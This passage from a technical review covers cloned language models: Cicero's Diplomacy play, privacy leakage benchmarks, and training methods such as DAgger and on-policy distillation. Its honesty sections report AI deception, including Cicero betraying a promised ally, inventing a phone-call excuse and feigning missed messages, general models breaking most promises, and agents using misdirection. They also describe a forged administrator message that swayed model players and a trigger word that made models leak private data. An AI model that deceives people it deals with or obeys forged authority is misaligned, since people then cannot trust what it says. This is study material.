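Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but the opponents did not know they had been playing a program until the researchers told them after the games.

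Talking improved Cicero's coordination. In an average league game, 2.6 moves went ahead with support that Cicero gave to or received from another player. The average would have been 2.1 if Cicero had kept the orders it planned before each round of talks. The human players averaged 3.5.

Brown and colleagues also tested versions of Cicero in simulated games against six copies of an agent that only imitated people. If all seven players were equally good, each would average 14.3%.

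| Player facing six imitation agents | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% |
| Cicero | 32.0% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| The same, without intents or filters | 52.0% |

Against imitation agents, the number of messages mattered far more than their content. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so the imitation agents cooperated with anyone who wrote to them often. Sending more messages had little effect on copies of Cicero. Planning mattered a great deal, as a single imitation agent scored only 4.5% against six Ciceros.

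### Tactics or talk?

The league result didn't show how much of Cicero's success came from its messages. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, first had copies of Cicero play 180 games among themselves. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication gained 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, too little to distinguish from chance, while playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8.

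Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero playing the remaining powers. Cicero won 20 of them, but it was less successful at persuading people. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if the player made a suggested move that was not in the plan they had recorded before the talks. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade one another.

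The players knew that some of their opponents were programs and got fairly good at spotting them, which may have made them less willing to follow Cicero's suggestions. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's. Yet a program that compared messages with moves found broken commitments in only 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real, so these rates are rough. It also couldn't detect when someone betrayed a general alliance without having promised a specific move.

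These results support the claim that Cicero won mainly through tactics. Its messages may still have helped against people, who are easier to sway than Cicero, because the games among copies measured only how much messages helped against other Ciceros.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2023) after reading transcripts of its games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the area, and once England believed this, told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero cannot just have changed its mind, because it had made the plan with Germany before making the promise to England.

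Cicero's design left room for both broken and false promises. It made a new plan each time it sent or received a message, and nothing obliged it to keep an earlier promise. When choosing its final move, it maximised

expected score + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

where τ(a) is the probability that the cloned policy gave to the move after the conversation. Suppose the conversation made a promised move 90% likely and a betrayal 5% likely. The difference between their second terms is less than 0.009 points, so Cicero would choose the betrayal if it was worth any more than that. Promises about later turns had even less behind them. Cicero planned only its current move, and a model that imitated people filled in the rest of the intent.

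Some false statements had nothing to do with moves. After a technical fault kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The researchers had blocked about 100 words and phrases that often appeared in claims about things like time zones or previous games, but this excuse got through. Presumably people in the training data had given similar excuses, some of them true. The intent given to the model consisted of army and fleet movements, so it contained no information about whether an excuse was true.

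The dispute also depends on what counts as deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe, though it accepts that Cicero's makers tried to make it honest. By that standard, hiding an attack can be deceptive even if every message is true.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, described why it sometimes went silent in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to betray someone, all its candidate messages were honest about the plan, and a filter rejected them because sending them would have been bad strategy, so Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn, it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this from people, who often say so after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless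 Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player.

This is one insider's recollection, and it doesn't include how often this happened. It also doesn't quite match the published design, in which the value filter discarded only three of the eight candidates, so other filters may have rejected the rest. But it shows how honest intents could still lead to deception, because the system checked what Cicero wrote about its planned moves, and the excuse was about why it had not replied.

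### General-purpose models at the table

Language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Even models with 24 billion parameters could finish a game. The game's software still rejected 6–14% of the orders from the models they compared.

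For four of the models, a language model judge compared promises with the orders that followed. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. These figures can't be compared with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages rather than promises. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player's unit, but far fewer of their promises to stay out of a conflict. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the promises that required the least sacrifice. Lack of skill could also explain part of the pattern, since models often got support orders wrong, while staying out of a conflict may require no order.

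False claims of authority could also sway a model. When one player sent messages posing as an administrator's command, the other players, all run by Mistral Small, changed their allegiances about as often as under the best ordinary method of persuasion, but by more than twice as much. As with Russia's false thanks, the model responded to a message without checking whether the situation it implied was real.

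Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) returned to imitating human negotiators in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They fine-tuned three models on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the player gained supply centres. The models' mix of tactics, such as compliments, apologies and discussion of moves, became more like people's. The study did not test whether the models played better, and Cicero's ratings are a reason to measure that separately. The messages may also not have caused the gains, since a player in a strong position may gain centres whatever they write.

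Agents in other settings also mislead people without stating anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents playing the social deduction game Among Us and found that outright lies rarely seemed to help those under suspicion, while vague answers carried little risk. *Trilemma* (2026) tested agents that had to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done, and found that they used misdirection more often than false claims. In one experiment, an agent acted for a user, Alice, who privately wanted to avoid Bob. It accepted another appointment and gave that as the reason she was unavailable. When Alice had no objection to Bob, the agent asked to move the appointment instead.

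## Does a cloned model keep private information private?

A cloned model does not reliably keep private information private. It can repeat personal details from its training data, reveal what a user told it in confidence, or respond as if it had information that only the other person has. The first two are faults of language models in general, though fine-tuning can make both worse. The third can come directly from the demonstrations, when one author wrote both sides of a conversation.

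### Ten copies of a phone number

A model has memorised a piece of text if it can reproduce the text from its parameters. The log loss encourages memorisation. A model that knows nothing about a ten-digit phone number gives each digit a probability of 0.1 and incurs a loss of 23 nats in total. General knowledge of language cannot lower that loss, so training can lower it only by storing the number. Unusual details are therefore especially exposed to memorisation. Each extra copy of the record pushes the parameters further in the same direction.

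Pretraining uses the same loss, so the problem doesn't depend on supervised fine-tuning. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) checked Google's Gemma models on about a million passages from their training data. Every version trained in the ordinary way reproduced some passages exactly or almost exactly, although newer versions did so less.

The number of times a private detail must appear in fine-tuning data before it can be recovered varies a good deal between models. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with one or two billion parameters. Each appeared between one and 50 times, and the models were trained on the data for three passes. At least half of the planted values became recoverable at ten copies in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma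 2 2B, but only at 50 copies in Gemma 3 1B. VaultGemma, which Google pretrained with a formal privacy guarantee, never reached half.

Noor and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) had found LoRA highly resistant to this kind of recovery. The difference may arise because Noor and colleagues assumed an attacker who already knew the text around the secret.

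Repetition also matters less when the personal details appear only in the prompts. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital summaries. A name's frequency in the training data explained only 24% of the variation in how often the 1-billion-parameter Llama produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a much higher learning rate, probably because they didn't help with the task.

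Fine-tuning did not always increase this leakage. In one test, a 3-billion-parameter Llama produced 558 different names from the summaries before fine-tuning and 1,236 after, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 1,002 to 310. The summaries were private, so before fine-tuning the models were presumably guessing common names. Counts like these therefore overstate memorisation unless one compares them with the original model's counts.

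### Kate's doctor's appointment

A model can also leak a secret that appears in its prompt but not in its training data. An assistant that reads someone's email and calendar needs a fact for one task and has to leave it out of the next. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applies contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that privacy means information flows in ways that fit the setting. Whether a flow is proper depends on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms and purpose of sharing it. A hospital may use a patient's history to treat the patient, but it violates the norm if it sends the same history to an insurer for marketing. Cicero's filter for leaked plans did not check whether sharing information fit the setting in this sense.

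There is a good argument that demonstrations are a poor way to teach a model to keep private information private. Suppose an assistant reads in a calendar that Kate is seeing a doctor on Tuesday, and tells a client that Kate is busy that day. If the record contains only the message, it doesn't show that the assistant knew about the doctor. If the record includes the calendar, the loss favours leaving the doctor out, but people seldom write down which rule they followed, and several would explain the omission: never mention health, never explain an absence, or keep emails to clients short.

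Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this argument in *Privacy Collapse*. They generated 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant used whatever emails and files it judged relevant. In the other, it asked the user before looking at them. Neither answer contained a privacy violation. The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on 493 scenarios from *PrivacyLens* (2024), a benchmark of what agents share when they act for a user.

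Models trained on the assistant that took information without asking chose the right option 70% less often, on average, than before fine-tuning. For GPT-4o mini the fall was 98%. Training on the assistant that asked first changed accuracy by less than 1.5%. Some ordinary datasets also reduced accuracy, by 17–24% for emotional conversations or customer support and by about 20% for code that printed its internal variables. Training on school mathematics hardly reduced it at all. Goel and colleagues also ran a standard test of harmful behaviour on the models trained on emotional and support conversations. The results changed by at most 2%, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the problem.

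The result supports the narrower claim that demonstrations that never show restraint can destroy restraint a model already had, even when everything in them is proper. Demonstrations in which the assistant asked first preserved that restraint but didn't improve it. In another experiment, a trigger word in the prompt marked the examples in which the assistant took information without asking. The models then leaked more when the word was present and behaved normally otherwise. Cloning can evidently teach a model when to be discreet if the demonstrations contain a visible cue, but real correspondence rarely has one.

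### Leaks and omissions

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* introduced ConfAIde, an early benchmark for judgements about when to share private information. In its hardest part, three people at a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague, who then joins them. The model has to write a summary for everyone or a list of tasks for the colleague. Even with instructions to respect privacy, GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. Both models date from 2023, and this part used only 20 transcripts.

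The chance of a leak in a single message understates the risk to someone who uses an assistant every day. If each message has a 1% chance of revealing a particular fact, 40 messages have a 33% chance. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured how leaks accumulate, using ten invented people. The models had about 147 stored facts on each person and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1% of the facts over one task, 9.6% over 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it wrote each message five times. It often kept to the right subject but gave too much detail. When writing to a financial aid office, it included 82% of the financial facts the office needed and 14% of those it should have left out.

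*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on both benchmarks and on its own test, which also counted responses that left out something the task needed.

| Model | PrivacyLens: leaks | CIMemories: facts wrongly revealed | CIMemories: needed facts included | PrivacyAlign: leaks | PrivacyAlign: omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 3% | 46% | 23% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38% | 3% | 37% | 28% | 37% |
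| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 17% | 60% | 41% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 46% | 9% | 44% | 39% | 46% |

Claude Opus 4.7, tested only on PrivacyAlign, leaked private information in 34% of cases and had the fewest omissions, at 11%. In one case, it was asked to send an aid official the names, family sizes and registration numbers of households due for extra rations, and it added the children's medical measurements.

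None of these figures measures how often models leak private information in everyday use. Tamber and colleagues kept only scenarios in which some model had already leaked. PrivacyLens counts some details as sensitive even when the user has asked the agent to send them, such as a patient's questions for a fertility clinic. CIMemories used GPT-5.5 to label which facts were private, and GPT-5.5 also got the best score. Like the earlier tests of finished models, these figures can't isolate the effect of cloning. Still, the differences between developers seem real. *PiSAs* (2026), which tests agents that serve several users at once, found the most violations in Kimi models and the fewest in OpenAI's, including GPT-5.6.

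Telling the model to be careful with private information helps somewhat. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's violations in CIMemories only by making it share less of everything. Tamber and colleagues had better results with newer models. A privacy instruction cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 23% to 15% without adding omissions, although it made the two Claude models they tested omit more.

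### One author for two speakers

Keeping a secret also requires knowing who already knows it. Developers often generate training conversations by having one model write both speakers, so the model has access to both characters' secrets. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared such scripts with conversations between two separate agents, each of which saw only its own character's goal and secrets. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B generated the conversations, and GPT-4 judged how far the characters achieved their goals.

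The scripts scored significantly higher, and people found them more natural. Zhou and colleagues also let the separate agents read each other's private information. The agents then did about as well as the scripts at finding a mutual friend, but still did worse at bargaining. Missing information therefore explains much of the gap in the cooperative task, but less of it in the competitive one.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations and tested it as two separate agents. It now sounded as natural as the scripts. When bargaining over a sale, the scripted characters had reached a deal 94% of the time, the original agents 30%, and the fine-tuned agents 93%. The fine-tuned agents had probably learned that buyers and sellers always agree, rather than how to bargain.

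Performance at finding a mutual friend hardly improved. The friend's name came up about 13% of the way through the scripted conversations on average, compared with 39% for the original agents, because the scripts' author knew the answer. The fine-tuned model learned to guess early without knowing the answer. In one example, the original agent read out five friends' names and found the shared one. The fine-tuned agent asked about Chris, described his taste for mountain biking, and then tried Demetrius. As with the painter's birthplace, the demonstrations contained an answer that the model had no way to work out.

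GPT-3.5 struggled with private information before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not cause all of this failure, but the confident guessing came from the demonstrations. Writing each side separately, with only that speaker's information, would remove the cause of the guessing, but the conversations would be wordier and less successful. Zhou and colleagues suggest selecting the data more carefully, or having the model note what its partner seems to know. The models are old, and newer ones may fail less often, but even a better model writing both sides of a conversation would still include knowledge that the speakers lack.

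### Deleting records

The simplest protection against memorisation is to remove personal details, or at least duplicate records, before training. Removing personal details does little harm to performance when the task doesn't need them, as with patients' names in a follow-up plan. It does more harm when the model has to learn to handle names and addresses, and no filter finds every detail.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* that removing some people's details could cause a model to memorise other people's. Adding details increased memorisation of other people's details by up to 7.5 times. A developer who deletes one person's record on request therefore has to test whether the retrained model has memorised anyone else's.

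Szep and colleagues tried to fix privacy leaks after fine-tuning, for example by training the model to prefer text with names masked. These methods balanced privacy and performance more consistently than adding noise during training, but they needed a good set of examples of what to hide.

Filtering the training data can also reduce the harm to privacy. Goel and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the tenth of the emotional conversations that pushed it furthest from privacy-preserving answers. When GPT-4o mini was trained without them, its accuracy fell by 15% instead of 24%. Mixing in better examples was less effective. When half of the examples of an assistant that took information without asking were replaced with examples of one that asked first, accuracy still fell by 65%.

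### A limit on what one record can change

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, let A be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. If we ignore it, ε = 1 means that including a record can make any result at most e (about 2.72) times as likely. If a model trained without Ana's record had a one-in-a-million chance of printing her phone number, training on the record could raise that chance to at most about 2.72 in a million. At ε = 5, the limit would be about 148 in a million.

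The usual method caps the influence of each example on each training step and then adds random noise. Noor and colleagues tested the two parts separately. With the cap alone, half the planted values became recoverable at 50 copies instead of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B, but the threshold didn't change in Gemma 3 1B. With noise as well, at ε = 5, they recovered nothing from any model, even at 50 copies. The formula doesn't guarantee this result, because it covers only a single record. For 50 copies of a record, the exponent can grow to 250, which makes the bound too loose to rule out recovery. The result is good evidence about the recovery methods they tried, but it doesn't guarantee that better ones would fail.

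Models lose the most usefulness when all of pretraining is private. Google trained VaultGemma at ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens and detected no memorised text. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, it scored 39%, compared with 61%. Gemma 3 also had a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. Google judged VaultGemma's performance to be similar to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. General knowledge may have suffered so badly because the method treats a fact that only a few documents mention much like a personal detail.

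Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less computation, but it leaves the pretraining data unprotected. In the hospital study, this approach cut one measure of leakage by more than 60%, though training was unstable and results varied between runs. Differential privacy at any stage of training does not stop an assistant from repeating a secret from its prompt, because the guarantee covers only training records.

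### Rewarding the right disclosures

Researchers have turned to reinforcement learning to protect secrets in the prompt, because it can penalise leaks that the model itself produces. The reward also has to penalise omissions, or the model can score well by outputting almost nothing.

An earlier method, CI-RL, rewarded outputs that contained phrases from one list and penalised those that contained phrases from another. Tamber and colleagues found that the lists contradicted each other in 5% of its examples, and that paraphrased secrets were not penalised. They instead collected 3,516 judgements, with reasons, from 599 people on whether agents' messages leaked or omitted something. During training, a copy of the original model was given these judgements to refer to when it compared new messages.

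A 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model then leaked private information in 29% of cases, down from 56%, and omitted something needed in 51%, down from 53%. The share of messages with neither fault rose from 19% to 33%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, leaks fell from 75% to 41%, but omissions rose from 41% to 49%. A separate reward model, trained on people's preferences and their labels for leaks but not for omissions, reduced Nemotron's leaks slightly further but raised its omissions to 62%.

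*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) shows why a lower leak rate can mislead. It trained agents to decide when to act and when to refuse, then tested them on PrivacyLens. Leaks fell from 32% to 26% for a Qwen 2.5 model, which also became slightly more helpful. For Phi-4, leaks fell from 38% to 32%, but helpfulness dropped from 2.61 to 2.27 on a three-point scale. Among Phi-4's helpful responses, the leak rate barely changed, from 42% to 41%.

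Results are much better when the prompt states who may know what. *Contextual Candour* (2026) trained models to give different roles different amounts of detail under a written policy. Leaks fell from 47% with the policy alone to 6% after reinforcement learning, and the answers stayed largely correct. Most private conversations come with no such policy, and people disagree about what it would be. Pairs of Tamber's annotators agreed only 78% of the time on whether a message leaked private information.

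## Which training methods repair these weaknesses, and what do they cost?

No single method repairs all the weaknesses of cloning. Choosing better demonstrations takes few resources, but it can't supply situations the demonstrator never encountered. Letting the model make its own attempts does supply them, but requires a teacher or grader throughout training.

### Keeping only the right answers

The smallest change is to keep the training method and drop the bad demonstrations. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that this already does part of the work of reinforcement learning (RL). Suppose a right answer earns a reward R of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. RL tries to maximise the model's average reward, J. If the demonstrator sometimes gives every answer that the model gives, J can be written as an average over the demonstrator's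 answers:

J = average of R(y) × π(y | x) / π_demo(y | x)

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the next step. For any positive number u, u is at least 1 + ln u. Applying this to the ratio of probabilities gives

J ≥ average of R(y) ln π(y | x) + a constant

The constant doesn't depend on the model, and the other term is minus the log loss over the right answers only. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on filtered demonstrations therefore raises a lower bound on the reward.

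The bound can be loose. Suppose the demonstrator gives the one right answer half the time. The reward and the bound are both 0.5 if the model does the same, but if the model always gives the right answer, the reward is 1 and the bound is only 0.85. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the gap widens as the model moves away from the policy that produced the data. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by giving more weight to demonstrations to which the model now assigns a higher probability than a reference policy did. They keep the weights between 0.2 and 1.8, and report 66.7% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest.

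*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which introduced the reweighting described earlier, explains SFT's weaknesses differently. It rewrites SFT as a form of RL in which only an exact copy of the demonstration earns a reward, and that reward is divided by the probability the model gave the demonstration. An answer the model would write once in 100 attempts then counts 100 times as much as one it would certainly write, so a few surprising demonstrations can dominate training. The reweighting multiplies by the same probability, which cancels the division. But the model then learns least from the demonstrations that differ most from what it already does.

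Filtering also keeps training stable. If the objective penalised wrong answers by subtracting their log probability, training could improve the objective without limit by pushing those probabilities towards zero, which can wreck the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that dropping the wrong answers avoids this. It also describes STaR and ReST, in which the model writes the answers itself and trains on the good ones.

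Filtering requires a checker and discards some data. It works best on answers that a program can check, and it doesn't help with hidden information, such as a painter's birthplace.

### Asking the demonstrator again

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", adds the situations that skilled demonstrators avoid. It works as follows:

1. Train a model on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the model and record the situations it reaches.
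3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new model, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can take some of the actions, so that a weak model doesn't spend the whole round in hopeless positions.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Recording more laps by a human player didn't help the cloned model, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's training data included these stuck positions and the planner's way out of them.

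The third test of DAgger, reading handwritten words letter by letter, was the closest to language modelling. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which used the model's own guesses for that input, raised it to 85.5%. The gain was modest, perhaps because only one input depended on the model's earlier guesses.

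To guarantee that error grows linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the task, the method needs a number of rounds proportional to uH, where u is the loss from one wrong action and H is the length of the task. Human demonstrators also find it slow and awkward to say what they would do in a situation they didn't create. A stronger language model can answer such questions cheaply, which has revived interest in the method.

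Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small coding agents this way. At each turn, either the student or its 30-billion-parameter teacher was chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns fell as training went on. The teacher wrote what it would have done at every turn, whichever model acted, and the student trained on that. The table shows the share of 466 real software bugs that each agent fixed. It also includes on-policy distillation, in which the student acts alone and the teacher scores its tokens.

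| Training | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful sessions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Cloning accounted for most of the improvement, and DAgger added another four to six points. DAgger's lead over on-policy distillation is only 17 or 18 bugs at each size, so chance may explain some of it. The comparison with RL is unfair because RL was trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on 2,338.

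Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. During SFT, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. With DAgger it stayed near 0.10. The later training on the teacher's sessions had made the student worse at copying the teacher in these situations, which is good evidence of distribution shift in a modern agent.

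*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) criticises DAgger for treating every correction from the teacher as right, even though a language model makes mistakes too. It also criticises DAgger for requiring a correction at every step, when many steps can only be judged later. In the paper's alternative, the teacher corrects only the first error and the student then continues alone. A check on the outcome removes the teacher's bad corrections.

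### A score for every token

On-policy distillation needs no written corrections. The student model writes an attempt, the teacher model reads it once, and training compares the probabilities that the two gave to each token. For an attempt with tokens y₁, …, y_H, the loss is

loss = Σₜ [ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − ln π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, that token adds 2.3 nats to the loss. The loss averaged over the student's attempts is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

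*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the scoring with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the question only as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the words that began this mistaken reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier words.

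The loss above is called the reverse KL divergence, KL(student, teacher). Ordinary cloning minimises the forward divergence, KL(teacher, student). Both are zero at the same policy if the student can match the teacher exactly, but they differ if it can't. Suppose a teacher, when asked to name a large American city, says "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, and a small student can manage only one of the two policies below.

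| | New York | Los Angeles | Nonsense, such as "New Angeles" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Student that spreads | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that settles | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The forward divergence is lower for the student that covers both good answers but writes nonsense 30% of the time, while the reverse divergence is lower for the one that nearly always outputs "New York". Minimising the reverse divergence therefore gives more reliable answers but less variety, which matters if RL follows.

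Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced the general method for language models in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). They used Google's T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. Neither direction of the divergence was best for every task.

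According to Thinking Machines Lab, the Qwen3 team raised a model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours of RL, or to 74.4% with 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. In its own experiment, the company fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 of another model's solutions, which brought its score to 60%, and then raised it to 70% with on-policy distillation. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the compute used to generate the extra solutions.

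The SFT figure is an extrapolation, and these comparisons leave out the training needed to produce a good teacher, which has to learn a skill before a student can copy it with little training. In another of the company's experiments, RL took 70 steps to improve a model, and on-policy distillation then transferred the improvement to the original model in fewer than ten.

The teacher's scores are useful only if the student's attempts are already reasonably good. Agarwal and colleagues started from students that had already gone through SFT. Li and colleagues trained coding agents without this step, and on-policy distillation lagged behind DAgger early in training because the student soon got lost. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models need compatible ways of thinking, and that the teacher must be able to do something the student hasn't already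 seen in training, not just score higher on tests.

The method could in principle reduce false confidence. In the earlier example of the painter with ten equally likely birthplaces, suppose the teacher gives the right town a probability of 99%, each wrong town 0.05% and "I'm not sure" 0.55%. A student that doesn't know the town says "I'm not sure" 0.55% of the time if it minimises the forward divergence, but 34% of the time if it minimises the reverse divergence, which steers it away from answers that the teacher would usually give a very low probability. This depends entirely on the teacher giving "I'm not sure" a higher probability than any particular wrong town, and the calculation doesn't show that the effect occurs in practice.

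### Editing failed web sessions

The makers of closed models seldom reveal the token probabilities that on-policy distillation needs. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) presents a way around this for web-browsing agents. The student model first clones the teacher model's successful sessions, then attempts the tasks itself. The teacher finds the first mistake in each failed session and rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and action at every step from there on.

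The rewritten steps were hard for the student to learn from. Their perplexity was several times that of the student's own text, mostly because the teacher reasons in a different style. The actions that fixed the failures accounted for only a few per cent of the loss, the same imbalance as in the button game.

Ishmam and Marino therefore show the teacher examples of the student's writing and ask for corrections in that style. During training, they also give more weight to the parts of the reasoning that make the corrected action more probable. On a set of web tasks, their students scored about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than those trained by cloning, RL or other uses of teacher edits, and the improvement carried over to live websites. The drawback is that a frontier model has to read and rewrite every failure.

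### A teacher that has seen the answer

A developer with demonstrations but no stronger model can use the student as its own teacher. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, give one copy of the model the question and a demonstration, and ask it to write an answer of its own. This copy is the teacher. The student sees only the question, writes an attempt, and trains to bring its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. For a question x and a demonstration c, the loss is

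loss = KL(π(· | x), π_teacher(· | x, c))

Tokens that become more probable once the model has seen the demonstration are, in effect, rewarded. (Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method with this reverse divergence but found that the forward one worked better in practice.)

The method relies on the model's ability to use a demonstration in its prompt. On a test of choosing the right software tool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and all of them with one. With demonstrations in the prompt, its answers also had a KL divergence of only 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

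Self-distillation also taught new facts better than SFT did. The researchers trained models on questions about natural disasters that happened after the models' original training data ended. The SFT models answered 80% of direct questions fully correctly, and the self-distilled models answered 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the figures were 80% and 98%.

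SFT and self-distillation differed most when the demonstrations gave medical answers without long reasoning. SFT lowered the accuracy of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model trained to reason at length, from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its answers by about 30%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length. The demonstrations left out the reasoning behind their answers, and the teacher in self-distillation filled it in using the model's own way of reasoning.

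Training with this method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with SFT because the model was poor at learning from an example in its prompt, but a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. It was also difficult to use the method to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does.

Because the teacher is given a text that the student isn't, the student sometimes learned to begin answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training suppressed this, though Shenfeld and colleagues call it a heuristic fix. They also left noisy demonstrations to future work.

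### How much does a model forget?

Fine-tuning on one task can damage others, as Kaplan and colleagues found with facts. RL seems to do less damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that did equally well on the new task. The RL versions kept nearly all their old abilities, while the SFT versions that did better on the new task lost more of theirs.

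Their explanation is that many policies can solve a task, and RL tends to find one close to where it started. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and that A and B are both right. Removing C and keeping the rest in proportion makes the model always right, with A at 86% and B at 14%, a KL divergence of 0.36 nats from the old policy. If the demonstrators all happened to write B, perfect cloning would also make the model always right, but with B at 100% and a divergence of 2.3 nats.

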